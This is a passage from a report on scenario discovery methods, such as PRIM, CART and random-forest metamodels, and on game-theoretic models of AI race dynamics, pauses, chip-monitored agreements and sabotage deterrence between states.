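Ter Horst and colleagues published the comparison in 2026 without PCA-PRIM. Some figures for PRIM and CART differ from those in the thesis by up to four percentage points, but the conclusion is the same. HHCART(D) did not outperform the older methods, since any gain in coverage or density came with more complicated rules.

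That conclusion depends on how much readability counts. In an earlier stage of the thesis, ter Horst ran six oblique trees and CART on eight shapes in two and three dimensions, at four levels of fuzziness. When both trees had three levels of splits, HHCART(D), one of the oblique trees, covered more than 90% of the target in two dimensions, while CART covered about 80%. In three dimensions, HHCART(D) covered more than 75% and CART about 55%. However, an official would struggle to follow the questions in the oblique tree.

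These studies measure readability only by counting regions and inputs. Parker and colleagues evaluated scenarios more directly, using behavioural experiments and structured interviews with decision-makers.

The thesis also tested what happens when a dataset contains many inputs that have no effect, which is likely in a large policy model. It added as many as 27 such inputs to one of the three-dimensional shapes, for a total of 30. HHCART(D) did about as well as before, while the coverage of another oblique tree began to fall at ten inputs. The test did not include PRIM or CART, so it doesn't show how these extra inputs would affect them.

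### Categories and more than two outcomes

Rotation is of little use when the important inputs are categories, because a category such as "matches the pause" can't be meaningfully added to a number of months. Ter Horst had this problem with a simulation of the European energy system that had 46 uncertain inputs. He was looking for the conditions under which renewables supply more than 40% of energy in 2050, which happened in 46% of 10,000 runs.

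PRIM's densest useful box restricted two categorical inputs and had a density of 72% and a coverage of 51%. PCA-PRIM gave identical results because it doesn't rotate categorical inputs. CART needed three boxes to reach a density of 65% and a coverage of 66%. HHCART(D) produced long rules that were equivalent to rules about one input at a time. Nobody knows the right answer for this model, so the test cannot show how much each method missed. It suggests, however, that more flexible boundaries add little where categorical inputs dominate.

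A smaller change to PRIM works better with categories. The corrected rules that Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen tested, which allow for the number of runs each cut removes, change only the order of the cuts, so the resulting boxes are no harder to read. The gain was confined to data with categories:

- In 882 runs of the renewable energy study, where all nine inputs were continuous, the old and new rules gave the same boxes until density reached 100%.
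- In 286 runs of a model of the global economy, where the inputs were integers, the differences were minor.
- In 20,000 runs of a European energy model that mixed continuous, integer and categorical inputs, the new rules did better on both coverage and density.

Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen made a separate change for outcomes that fall into more than two classes. The modified PRIM removes the slice $b$ from the box $B$ that gives the largest fall in Gini impurity per run removed,

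$$\frac{I_B - I_{B-b}}{n_B - n_{B-b}},$$

where $n$ is the number of runs in each box.

Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen tested the Gini version on the 286 runs of the global economy model, which fell into five classes of interest and a remainder. It explained two classes well but found no box for one class and no clear explanation for the other two. Running ordinary PRIM once for each class gave short explanations of all five, but their quality varied. One box contained nearly all the runs in its class, while another contained only 13 of 28. CART gave useful explanations for three classes. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen call the results for the Gini version inconclusive and suggest using all three approaches together.

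Gini impurity has another drawback for a government that worries about one outcome more than others. It gives the same score to a box in which the country always keeps its lead and a box in which the race always ends in war. Running a separate PRIM search for each outcome directs the algorithm to the one that matters, but the boxes for different outcomes may overlap.

### Wider searches

PRIM makes the best available cut at each step, so an early cut may rule out a better box elsewhere. In 2016 Kwakkel and Cunningham proposed applying PRIM many times, each time to a random sample of the simulation runs, with repeats allowed, and sometimes using only a random subset of the inputs. Each application produces a series of boxes, and the analyst keeps only those that no other box beats on both coverage and density. The result is still an ordinary box, because the method selects boxes rather than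 averaging them.

*A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* replaces PRIM's cuts with an evolutionary search. The search scores boxes on coverage, density and the number of restricted inputs, and rejects those whose limits fail the quasi-p-value test. Kwakkel compared it with an improved use of PRIM, which runs the algorithm on many subsets of the inputs and merges the results.

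The evolutionary search did slightly better on all three measures but took a lot of computation. According to the 2019 article, both approaches found essentially the same regions. That agreement is reassuring about PRIM, because a much broader search of the same data did not find a different explanation of the failures. However, the comparison used data from two earlier policy studies, and PRIM might have more difficulty with a race model that has several separate regions of failure.

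### Getting more from a limited number of runs

Arzamasov and Böhm address the shortage of runs by training a statistical model to imitate the simulation. Such an imitation is called a metamodel. Theirs is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the simulation a few hundred times and label the failures.
2. Train the random forest to predict whether a run fails.
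3. Draw 100,000 new combinations of inputs and let the forest label them.
4. Run PRIM on the new data.

A later version of the work, *REDS* (2019), named the procedure Rule Extraction for Discovering Scenarios. The final rule is still a box, so it is as easy to read as any other. But PRIM's box now describes the forest, so it will be wrong wherever the forest misrepresents the simulation.

The method helps because PRIM has to estimate the share of failures in thin slices. If a slice contains $n$ runs and the true share of failures is $\mu$, an estimate from those runs has a variance of

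$$\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n}.$$

The forest can label so many new points that this source of error almost vanishes, leaving mainly the forest's own error. Using the forest is worthwhile if its error is smaller than the variance it removes.

Arzamasov and Böhm illustrate this with an artificial problem in which only two of five inputs matter. Among 400 runs, a slice that covers 5% of an irrelevant input's range contains about 20 runs, and the true share of failures is 8%. Estimates made directly from those runs were typically off by about 6 percentage points, compared with about 1.4 percentage points for estimates from 100,000 points labelled by the forest. The forest gave the better estimate for nine of the ten slices that PRIM could have removed first.

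The main experiment used 33 test problems: 32 mathematical functions and a simulation of an electricity grid. For each problem and sample size, Arzamasov and Böhm repeated the analysis 50 times and scored the boxes on 10,000 new points. The table shows averages over all problems. The area under the curve summarises the trade-off between coverage and density across the whole series of boxes. Consistency is the volume that boxes from two samples share, divided by the volume they cover together.

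| | PRIM, 400 runs | PRIM, 1,600 runs | PRIM with forest, 400 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 41.3 | 49.1 | 48.7 |
| Density of the last box | 81.1% | 91.1% | 91.4% |
| Inputs restricted | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.6 |
| Consistency | 42.6% | 47.2% | 53.3% |

With a quarter of the runs, the forest version matched PRIM on the first two measures and did better on the others. This is the basis for the claim that it saves about 75% of simulation runs. It also restricted far fewer irrelevant inputs. On the 19 problems where some inputs had no effect, PRIM's last box restricted an average of 2.8 such inputs with 400 runs, compared with 0.1 for the forest version. An official using the PRIM box might therefore have looked for information about a rival that didn't affect the outcome.

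The saving is an average, and it shrinks when there are many simulation runs. With 1,600 runs, the forest raised the area under the curve only from 49.1 to 50.8. On the electricity grid, its boxes were less consistent than PRIM's at the smallest sample sizes, partly because they were smaller. The same experiment tested Kwakkel and Cunningham's repeated application of PRIM, which raised the area under the curve by at most 1.5 points with 400 simulation runs and 0.2 points with 1,600.

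If a race model takes an hour per run, 1,600 runs would take one processor 67 days and 400 runs would take 17. Using the forest could therefore let an analyst test four policies in the time otherwise needed for one. It is likely to work less well for rare failures. If only 8 of 400 runs end in war, the forest has only eight examples of war to train on, and drawing 100,000 new points adds no information about the conditions that lead to it. An analyst could use some of the saved time to run the real simulation inside and just outside the final box.

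### Probabilities instead of boxes

Logistic regression estimates the chance that a run fails for each combination of inputs, without drawing a box. This suits models with chance events, where the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. For fast takeoffs in the pause example, a fitted formula might be

$$P(\text{failure}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,L - 6r}}.$$

If the expected lead at the end of the pause is zero, half of the runs fail. If the country is expected to be two months ahead, 12% fail, and if it is expected to be two months behind, 88% fail. Officials who could accept a failure rate of 10% would need $L$ to exceed $6r$ by about 2.2 months. The formula follows the slanted boundary without any rotation, and officials can wait until after the analysis to choose how cautious to be.

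However, it is harder to use than a box because the acceptable lead changes with the rival's effort. The simple form also adds up each input's influence, but in the example a fast takeoff matters only if the lead is short. The analyst would have to add a term for that combination or fit fast and slow takeoffs separately.

Gradient boosted trees can find such combinations without help. The algorithm builds many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The combined model can follow curved boundaries, but hundreds of trees are too many to read, so analysts must rely on charts of its predictions.

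Reed Group's *Intro to Scenario Discovery*, a set of training exercises, teaches both methods, but there is little evidence on how they compare with PRIM. Ter Horst and colleagues describe the benefits and drawbacks of logistic regression as unclear, and none of the four earlier comparisons they identify included logistic regression or boosted trees.

### Choosing a method for a race model

Many outcomes in a race depend on differences, such as a lead minus a delay, so slanted boundaries are likely. Giving PRIM the difference as an input, as in the pause example, is simpler than rotating the data and also works where rotation fails. For example, if the length of the pause, $D$, is uncertain too, the remaining lead is $L - Dr$ and the boundary is curved, so neither PCA-PRIM nor an oblique tree can follow it exactly.

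Treating the rival's intent as a category can remove the slant. Suppose the rival either matches the pause, ignores it and gains six months, or exploits it and gains nine months by also stealing the paused system. Each response is equally likely to appear in a run, and leads are spread evenly from 0 to 12 months. Among runs with a fast takeoff, the pause then fails in two boxes:

- The rival ignores or exploits the pause, and the lead is under six months. This box contains 80% of the failures.
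- The rival exploits the pause, and the lead is between six and nine months. This box contains the other 20%.

Both boxes have a density of 100%, and an official could understand them quickly. But they are simple because the modeller left out every intermediate response, such as a rival that slows down by half. If such responses are plausible, the boxes' simplicity reflects how the modeller defined intent as much as how the race behaves.

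Chance events limit how accurate any rule can be. Suppose accidents and breakthroughs shift the lead at the end of the pause by up to two months in either direction, with every shift equally likely. Compared with the model without chance, the density of the box $L - 6r < 0$, $T < 24$ falls from 100% to 85% and its coverage from 100% to 84%. No other rule based on the same inputs could beat it on both measures, but an analyst who saw those figures might waste weeks looking for a better algorithm. Running the model several times with identical inputs would show how much of the shortfall comes from chance.

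## Scenario discovery in real policy decisions

Researchers at RAND have used robust decision making to study American policy on renewable energy, terrorism insurance and munitions. The energy study is the easiest to check because its runs are public, so anyone can repeat the search for failures. The insurance and munitions studies are closer to AI competition because a policy's outcome depends partly on what an enemy does.

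### A renewable energy target

The simplified box from Bryant and Lempert's renewable energy data captures about three-quarters of the runs in which the 25% requirement was too expensive. It has three conditions:

- The supply of biomass is low.
- The backstop price is high. This is the price of further biomass once the ordinary supply runs out.
- Consumers cut their energy use only slightly when prices rise.

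The requirement creates a large demand for biomass, and if biomass is scarce, suppliers must turn to the expensive backstop. Consumers could reduce this demand by using less energy, but under the third condition they hardly do. An official could add a clause that relaxes the requirement when the price of biomass passes a limit, then rerun the model with the revised policy.

Congress never made the target binding, so there are no actual costs to compare with the box. Even if the target had become law, there would have been only one case to compare. The policy was affordable in 27 of the 95 runs in the box, so acceptable costs under all three conditions would have been consistent with the box.

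A government that decided against an AI pause because of a vulnerability map would likewise never learn whether the pause would have failed.

### Insurance against terrorism

After the attacks of September 2001, many American businesses struggled to buy terrorism insurance. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which required insurers to offer it and committed the federal government to paying part of any very large loss. The Act was due to expire at the end of 2007.

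*Trade-Offs Among Alternative Government Interventions in the Market for Terrorism Insurance* (Dixon, Lempert and colleagues, May 2007) compared keeping the Act, extending it and having no government programme. RAND's *Federal Role in Terrorism Insurance* (2007) examined what would happen if the Act expired and what changes might make insurance against nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks easier to obtain and afford.

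An example with invented numbers shows why it is not obvious when the programme fails. Suppose businesses insure 60% of their property if the programme exists and 30% if it does not. With the programme, insurers pay the first \$8 billion of insured losses and the government pays the rest. Without it, insurers pay all insured losses. In both cases, the government compensates some uninsured victims. The table shows the government's total bill.

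| Damage from the attack | Government compensates half of uninsured losses: with / without programme | Government compensates four-fifths: with / without programme |
|---|---|---|
| \$10 billion | \$2.0 billion / \$3.5 billion | \$3.2 billion / \$5.6 billion |
| \$20 billion | \$8.0 billion / \$7.0 billion | \$10.4 billion / \$11.2 billion |
| \$40 billion | \$24.0 billion / \$14.0 billion | \$28.8 billion / \$22.4 billion |

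The programme can be said to fail when it costs taxpayers more than having no programme would. By that definition, it always fails for attacks that cause more than about \$27 billion in damage and never fails for those that cause less than about \$13 billion. Between those amounts, whether it fails depends on how generous Congress would be to the uninsured. Two people who disagree about the chance of an attack could still agree on these conditions.

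In *Evaluating Alternatives for Renewing TRIA in an Uncertain World*, Dixon, Lempert and colleagues (2008) distinguished mainly between types of attack. They concluded that the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) produced good outcomes for conventional attacks but did not deal effectively with the risks from nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological ones. A legislator could use this one condition to see where the Act is vulnerable without knowing anything about the algorithm.

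Congress renewed the Act in December 2007 for another seven years. The renewal kept what the analysis had found to work, but it left the main weakness in place because it did not require insurers to cover the unconventional attacks. The decision is consistent with RAND's findings, but they may not have influenced it, since insurers and property owners had also lobbied for renewal. Events have not tested the conclusions about large attacks either, as the government had still not paid a claim under the Act twenty years after it passed.

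### Buying munitions

An air force has to decide years in advance how many of each kind of weapon to buy. In a dissertation on precision-guided munitions, Loeb (2005) criticised the American process for predicting demand from a few specific war scenarios and for leaving cost out of the central calculation. Planners could not easily see how a stockpile's cost and effectiveness would trade off across different wars, so he used exploratory modelling to show these trade-offs.

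*Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied RDM to the mix of munitions that aircraft launch. In their simulation, a scenario generator produced many thousands of plausible twenty-year series of military campaigns, and a fast-running model allocated the available weapons to targets. The researchers could then test a buying strategy against a long series of campaigns, including the effect of each campaign on the stock available for the next.

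Lempert and colleagues began with a broad range of strategies, then moved to others that seemed likely to be more robust. They stress-tested these over many futures and looked for scenarios in which they were vulnerable. They examined how one strategy, Big+Deter-Mixed, performed in a "Moderate" and an "Extreme" scenario.

Lempert and colleagues found one strategy that was robust over a wide range of futures. Its success depended on both the intended mix of weapons and the rules for replacing them after each campaign. In another invented example, one air force holds 1,000 missiles and can replace 100 a year, while another holds 800 and can replace 300 a year. Each uses 700 in a war. If a second war begins two years later, the first air force has 500 missiles and the second has 700, although an analysis of a single war would have favoured the larger initial stockpile.

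A model of an AI pause could have the same flaw if it stopped on the day the pause ended. The country's position a year later would also depend on how quickly it could restart training and whether it had kept its researchers and computing capacity. The rules for this recovery are part of the policy, and an analyst could vary them along with the length of the pause.

Lempert and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and suggest how the Department of Defense could use RDM in its planning. The study shows that analysts can apply the method to a military problem, but it doesn't show that the department bought different weapons as a result.

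### Later work in defence

Military planners were still considering whether to adopt the method several years later. In *Air Force Capability Development Planning*, Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues (2019) reviewed analytical methods for a new US Air Force planning office. They concluded that methods for decisions under deep uncertainty could be the most suitable and highlighted RDM.

A more recent application is to the Royal Australian Navy, which is modernising its fleet and must recruit and promote enough people to crew it. *Multi-objective robust decision-making approach to a joint problem under deep uncertainty* (2026) combines a simulation of the workforce and ships with two methods of finding robust strategies. Each strategy sets rules for recruitment, promotion and the move to new ships, and is judged on measures that include the cost of surplus staff and the number of ships available.

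The two methods differ in when they account for uncertainty. Multi-objective robust decision making usually searches for good strategies under one set of assumptions, then stress-tests them over many futures. Multi-objective robust optimisation tests each candidate over many futures during the search itself. In the naval case, robust optimisation found more robust strategies but needed roughly ten times as much computation. That might be acceptable for a fast model, but a race model search that already takes two weeks would take about five months.

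This work deals with a navy's internal planning, where the main difficulty is matching people to ships. It gives little guidance on how to model an opponent. No scenario discovery study of competition between great powers appears to have been published since 2020, although military organisations do not publish all of their analysis.

### How people respond to the results

A box with high coverage and density is useful only if it helps people make better decisions. In two behavioural experiments by Parker and colleagues, users preferred more accurate scenarios. Studies of the algorithms often judge scenarios mainly by how few conditions they contain, and this result is some evidence against doing so. A scenario with slightly more conditions may be acceptable if it describes the failures better.

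However, a preference for a scenario does not show that it improves the decision. Gong and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, came closer to measuring whether scenarios improve decisions. They asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, with several objectives and a great deal of uncertainty. Participants used software to explore a large set of options. Some saw the future presented as scenarios, and others saw it as forecasts.

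Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but participants who saw scenarios were significantly more likely to choose strategies that did well over the full range of uncertainty. This seemed to be largely because they focused more on the worst futures.

That is an improvement if the aim is a robust strategy, as it is in RDM, but someone with good reason to trust the forecast might do better by following it. The experiment also concerned a fishery, and its participants had no opponent and no stake in the outcome, so the result may not carry over to officials in a crisis.

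In AI competition, focusing on the worst futures could support either pausing or accelerating. At worst, a pause may let an unfriendly rival take the lead, and accelerating may cause the country to lose control of its own system. Officials who saw only the conditions under which a pause fails would probably become more wary of pausing. Analysts would need to show them the failures of every serious alternative, using the same futures and comparable thresholds. Otherwise, the choice of which policy to stress-test could influence the decision more than the model's results.

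### Opponents who react

Most past uses of scenario discovery concern nature or markets, but the insurance study included attackers among its uncertainties. Treating the size and type of an attack as independent of policy on insurance is fairly reasonable, since terrorists are unlikely to choose targets according to who will pay for the damage. Insurers do respond to the policy, but they do not want it to fail.

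The munitions problem is harder because a large stock of weapons may deter a war, in which case the series of campaigns should depend on the buying strategy. A model that draws the wars first and then tests every stockpile against the same list would leave out this benefit. The name Big+Deter-Mixed suggests that deterrence was a consideration, but the study's abstract does not mention an enemy whose decision to fight depends on American stocks.

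The invented AI pause shows how much this can matter. So far, the rival's effort $r$ has been a random number between 0 and 1, and the pause fails in 10% of runs. Suppose instead that the rival knows the country's lead $L$. It works at full speed if that would put it ahead by the end of the six months, and otherwise it matches the pause. With a takeoff shorter than 24 months, the pause now fails whenever

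$$L < 6.$$

The share of failing runs doubles to 20%. The box $L < 6$, $T < 24$ contained every failure before, but only half of its runs failed, and now all of them do. The rule no longer includes the rival's effort, because the lead and what the rival wants now determine that effort.

If only half of the runs have this opportunistic rival, and in the other half the rival matches the pause whatever the lead, the pause fails in 10% of all runs, as it did when effort was random. The overall failure rate therefore doesn't distinguish the two models, although the pause fails for different reasons. When takeoff is fast, a lead of five months is never enough against an opportunist, but with random effort it would be enough in five out of six runs.

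## Where policies fail in formal models of the AI race

The opportunistic rival in that example follows a rule that the modeller made up. Game theorists instead derive a rival's behaviour from its possible gains and losses. They assign a payoff to each combination of choices and look for equilibria, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Several published models of the AI race include a formula for the threshold between racing and restraint. Such a formula shows where a policy fails without a search through simulation runs.

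### Acceleration

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND report, models two countries that simultaneously choose whether to accelerate AGI development. Accelerating makes a country more likely to develop AGI first but reduces safety. The first country to develop AGI receives $A$ and the other receives $B$. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other is first with probability $x < 0.5$. If either accelerates, both lose $c$, which represents catastrophic risks such as losing control of the AI.

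The expected payoffs for one of the countries are as follows.

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | $0.5A + 0.5B$ | $xA + (1-x)B - c$ |
| Accelerate | $(1-x)A + xB - c$ | $0.5A + 0.5B - c$ |

Subtracting the first row from the second gives the gain from accelerating. If the rival holds back, the gain is

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) - c.$$

If the rival accelerates, a country gains $(0.5-x)(A-B)$ by accelerating too, which is positive when being first is worth more than being second. The cost $c$ does not affect this gain because the rival's acceleration has already imposed it on both countries.

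The outcome therefore depends on whether

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c.$$

If so, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off by $c$ if neither accelerated. If $c$ is larger than the left side, they are in a coordination game. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both equilibria, and a country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

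Suppose $A = 10$, $B = 2$ and $x = 0.25$ (invented numbers), which makes the left side 2. With a catastrophe cost of 1, a government would accelerate whatever it believed about its rival. With a cost of 3, the rival's intent would matter, because the government would regret accelerating if the rival was going to hold back, but not if the rival was going to accelerate.

Regret misses some of what goes wrong here. In the prisoner's dilemma, neither government regrets its own decision to accelerate, but both end up worse off than if both had held back. A failure threshold on the outcome itself could count this as a failure.

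In another version of the model, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Let $p$ be the chance that it does not arrive in a given round. Suppose that AI earns both countries the same in the meantime whatever they choose, and that if one accelerates, both accelerate from then on. The condition for mutual restraint in Abraham and colleagues' model then reduces to

$$c > (1-p)(0.5-x)(A-B).$$

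If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the cost in the example needs to exceed only 0.2 instead of 2. A country that cheats will probably not win at once, and it loses the benefits of restraint in all later rounds. But the threat of this loss deters cheating only if each country can tell when the other has accelerated.

### Regulation

Han and colleagues, in *To regulate or not*, use an evolutionary model of a race in which developers tend to copy whoever is doing better instead of calculating the best response to a rival. Let $s$ again be the factor by which unsafe developers are faster, and let $p_r$ be the chance that a disaster wipes out their gains.

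The boundaries are easiest to see in a short race with a prize so large that the cost of precautions hardly matters. Two safe developers each expect half the prize. Two unsafe developers also split it, but they earn it $s$ times as fast and keep it with probability $1-p_r$. Developers as a group therefore do better by being safe if

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

However, an unsafe developer always beats a safe one, and then receives the whole prize unless there is a disaster. In a population divided equally between the two types, safe developers earn more on average only if

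$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}.$$

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the two boundaries are 33% and 78%. Between them, developers drift towards unsafe practices although they would all do better with safe ones, so regulation helps. Above 78%, safe practices spread without regulation. Below 33%, unsafe practices spread and developers gain from them on average, so enforcing precautions would lower their average payoff. A regulator who also cared about the public might put the lower boundary elsewhere.

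Han and colleagues also found that in long races, regulators should encourage risk-taking under some conditions. Regulating every AI race would therefore fail for different reasons at different levels of risk, and the levels at which it fails would depend on the length of the race.

### A moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, ask when two states would each choose to pause work on superintelligence. Their model has five inputs:

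- $\Delta$ is the leader's advantage in capability. It is an index that combines computing power, research progress and economic size, so it is not measured in months.
- $W$ is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and $1-W$ to the loser.
- $C$ is the cost of losing control of superintelligence, as a multiple of the value of a safe win.
- $\sigma$ is technological uncertainty. When it is low, a small advantage almost decides the race.
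- $s$ is the safety level of a state that races. The main value, 0.85, gives a 15% chance of catastrophe if that state wins.

A pause in this model is closer to slow and very careful development than to a complete stop, because a state that pauses can still win. If both states pause or both race, the leader wins with probability

$$P(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta/\sigma}}.$$

If only one state races, its odds of winning are multiplied by $e^{(1-s)/\sigma}$, or about 4.5 when $s = 0.85$ and $\sigma = 0.1$.

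Roussel and colleagues divide the possible results into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Trust, both would pause if each expected the other to, but a mutual race is also stable. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the rival races. In Preemption, both race. Their formulas give the following ranges of $C$ for each world when $W = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$.

| World | No lead | Lead of $\Delta = 0.2$ |
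|---|---|---|
| Preemption | below 1.59 | below 1.35 |
| Subversion | never | 1.35 to 3.56 |
| Trust | 1.59 to 8.86 | never |
| Safe Harmony | above 8.86 | above 3.56 |

A leader thinking of pausing would want to know when the rival would race anyway. With these values of $s$ and $\sigma$, the rival races against a pausing leader if

$$C < 5.18 \, W \, P(\Delta) - 1.$$

The limit rises from 1.59 when the two states are level to 3.56 when $\Delta = 0.2$, so a larger lead makes the rival harder to satisfy. This may seem odd, since a rival that is far behind has less chance of winning.

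This is because the rival weighs the chance of winning that it gains by racing against the danger that it adds. At $\Delta = 0.2$, racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Catastrophe occurs only if the rival wins and its system goes wrong, which has a 5.7% chance, so the rival gains about 4.6 percentage points of winning for each point of catastrophe risk. When the states are level, racing raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%, but the risk of catastrophe is 12.3%, so it gains only 2.6 points for each point of risk. A state that is further behind gains more for each point of risk, so it must fear catastrophe more to be deterred from racing.

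Other inputs can offset the effect of the lead. At $\Delta = 0.2$, the limit falls from 3.56 to 2.19 if the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, because losing is then less bad. If the advantage stays at 1 but $\sigma = 0.2$, the limit falls to 1.57, because racing improves the rival's odds by less. The assumed safety level matters as much as either. The limit would be 5.93 if racing carried a 5% risk instead of 15%, and 1.79 if it carried a 30% risk.

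In Subversion, the moratorium fails as an agreement because the rival does not join. It does not fail if the test is regret, though, because the leader fears catastrophe more than losing and would still rather pause than race.

### A monitored agreement

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, ask whether a country would gain by cheating on agreements that rely on specially designed AI chips. Each chip would contain a secure processor that could prove what the chip had been used for, or block forbidden uses.

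Let keeping the agreement be worth 1 and winning a race be worth $U$. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. Let $d$ be the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and $w$ the chance that the first country to cheat wins if it does not. The agreement is stable if

$$U(1-d)w < 1.$$

In Aarne and Petrie's example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%. A country then gains from cheating only if it has a better than 74% chance of winning the race that follows. If the other country detects cheating almost at once, that chance should be close to 50%, and it rises the longer detection takes. If winning is worth 2, a 56% chance is enough, which leaves a much smaller margin above 50%.

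The report also claims that the agreement is stable at any speed of detection if $d$ exceeds $1/U$, but setting $w$ to 1 in the inequality shows that $d$ must exceed $1 - 1/U$. When winning is worth 1.5, this threshold is 33%, not the 67% given by the report's formula.

A country that is well ahead may refuse to sign the agreement. With an 80% chance of winning the race, its expected payoff would be 1.08 from racing and 1 from the agreement. It would sign only if it put the chance of catastrophe above about 17%, or if the rival offered concessions that made the agreement worth more than racing.

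If the chips only report violations, a country can respond quickly when its rival cheats, but both countries still have many unrestricted chips to race with once the agreement collapses. If the chips block violations, cheating is harder, but a country that gets around the restrictions gains a bigger advantage because its rival is still bound by them.

### A pause that becomes harder to police

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how many months a country has to detect cheating, which the inequality does not show. It considers a pause between a leader and a follower that is six months behind. At full speed, the leader would take 18 months to get from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Several of the main numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and are part of a scenario, not estimates.

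The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. Learning closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. The follower therefore needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, even though it is only six months behind.

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but each keeps acquiring chips. The later the follower starts cheating, the more research it can do right away. It needs 12 months to catch up if it starts cheating immediately, 8.6 months if it starts after one year, and 5.7 months if it starts after two.

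Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter it. In the example, complying is worth 2.5 to the follower, cheating successfully is worth 3.2, and getting caught in time leads to a race worth 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive when the chance of getting caught before catching up is about 32%. If monitoring produces findings at an average rate of $m$ per month and the follower needs $t$ months to catch up, the chance of getting caught is $1 - e^{-mt}$, so deterrence requires

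$$mt \geq 0.383.$$

As $t$ shrinks, the countries must monitor more intensively, but neither would spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. At the assumed price of 27 per unit of $m$, that buys at most 0.056 findings per month. The pause can therefore hold only while the follower would need at least 6.9 months to catch up, a condition that fails 18.9 months into the pause. The table shows how that date changes with the price of monitoring and with the time the leader needs to restart after discovering a violation.

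| Monitoring price | Last supportable month, immediate restart | Last supportable month, two-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 31.8 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 18.9 | 10.9 |
| Double | never | never |

(The model stops applying after month 31.8, because too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for cheating to succeed.)

An agreement may also be unsupportable before a certain date. The payoffs above assume that a race between the two countries carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. When Gan uses the 80% risk implied by the underlying scenario, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a violation by restarting, so its threat to restart isn't credible. Safety research during the pause gradually lowers the danger, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement is then supportable only between months 6.1 and 10.4. A search based on the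 assumption that more danger always helps an agreement would miss the 6.1-month limit.

Much also depends on how successful cheating is defined. In the model, the follower wins once it passes the paused leader. But even if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits all 36 months, the leader still completes its takeoff first, so this kind of cheating would fail if only finishing first mattered.

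### Threatened sabotage

A country could also try to deter a rival from racing by threatening to sabotage the rival's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). A state that made a bid for AI dominance would risk cyberattacks on its data centres or, in the extreme case, military strikes. The conditions under which this would work have mostly been argued in prose rather than derived from formal models.

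In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney considers whether China could deter American superintelligence projects by threatening to attack them. For the threat to work, China would have to expect that American superintelligence would leave it almost powerless and be willing to attack, and the United States would have to back down. If takeoff is too fast, China may not notice in time. If it is too slow, China may expect to keep up and so have little reason to risk a war. Delaney thinks a takeoff of months to years would probably leave time to respond.

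Visibility is the other main condition. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that each side needs to see enough of the other's work and be able to disrupt it. Countries could make the threat more stable by allowing some monitoring and limiting their AI infrastructure so that a sudden dash would take longer. *Refining MAIM*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that airstrikes on a rogue data centre would help only if there were a level of AI progress that others could detect and stop in time. There may be no obvious moment to act, because computing capacity and training runs grow gradually. Delaney replies that an unclear limit can still deter, because countries already avoid provoking each other without knowing exactly where the limits are.

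An invented example shows how these conditions could become inputs. Suppose a rival needs six months to notice a takeoff and stop it, and would risk an attack only if the leader were ahead by at least a quarter of the takeoff's length. With a six-month lead, the threat can work only if takeoff lasts between 6 and 24 months. If secrecy adds six months to the time the rival needs, the lower limit rises to 12 months. The threat fails when takeoff is either too short or too long, so PRIM would need two boxes to describe the failures.

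Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on threats of missile strikes and become dangerously unstable. Security measures that stop a rival from stealing a paused system might therefore make a crisis more violent.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat isn't credible. Delaney estimates a chance of about 25% that threats or attacks delay AI development by at least six months, based on rough probabilities of 70%, 60% and 60% for the three steps of the argument, each assuming the ones before it. This estimate is a personal judgement and doesn't show at which takeoff speeds the threat would work.

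Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also models sabotage, using a formal game, and finds that the United States and China would sabotage each other even though both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. Adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of a first strike to the game makes the situation less stable. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the fear of sabotage prevents a race, but in Root's basic game the countries sabotage each other when cooperation fails.

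### How the models treat the three unknowns

Most of these models leave out or simplify at least one of the unknowns that matter most for a pause.

| Source | Lead persistence | Takeoff speed | Rival intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Left out, as the countries start level | Left out, though one version includes the chance that AGI arrives | Follows from payoffs that both countries share |
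| Han and colleagues | Left out | Only the length of the race | Developers copy success |
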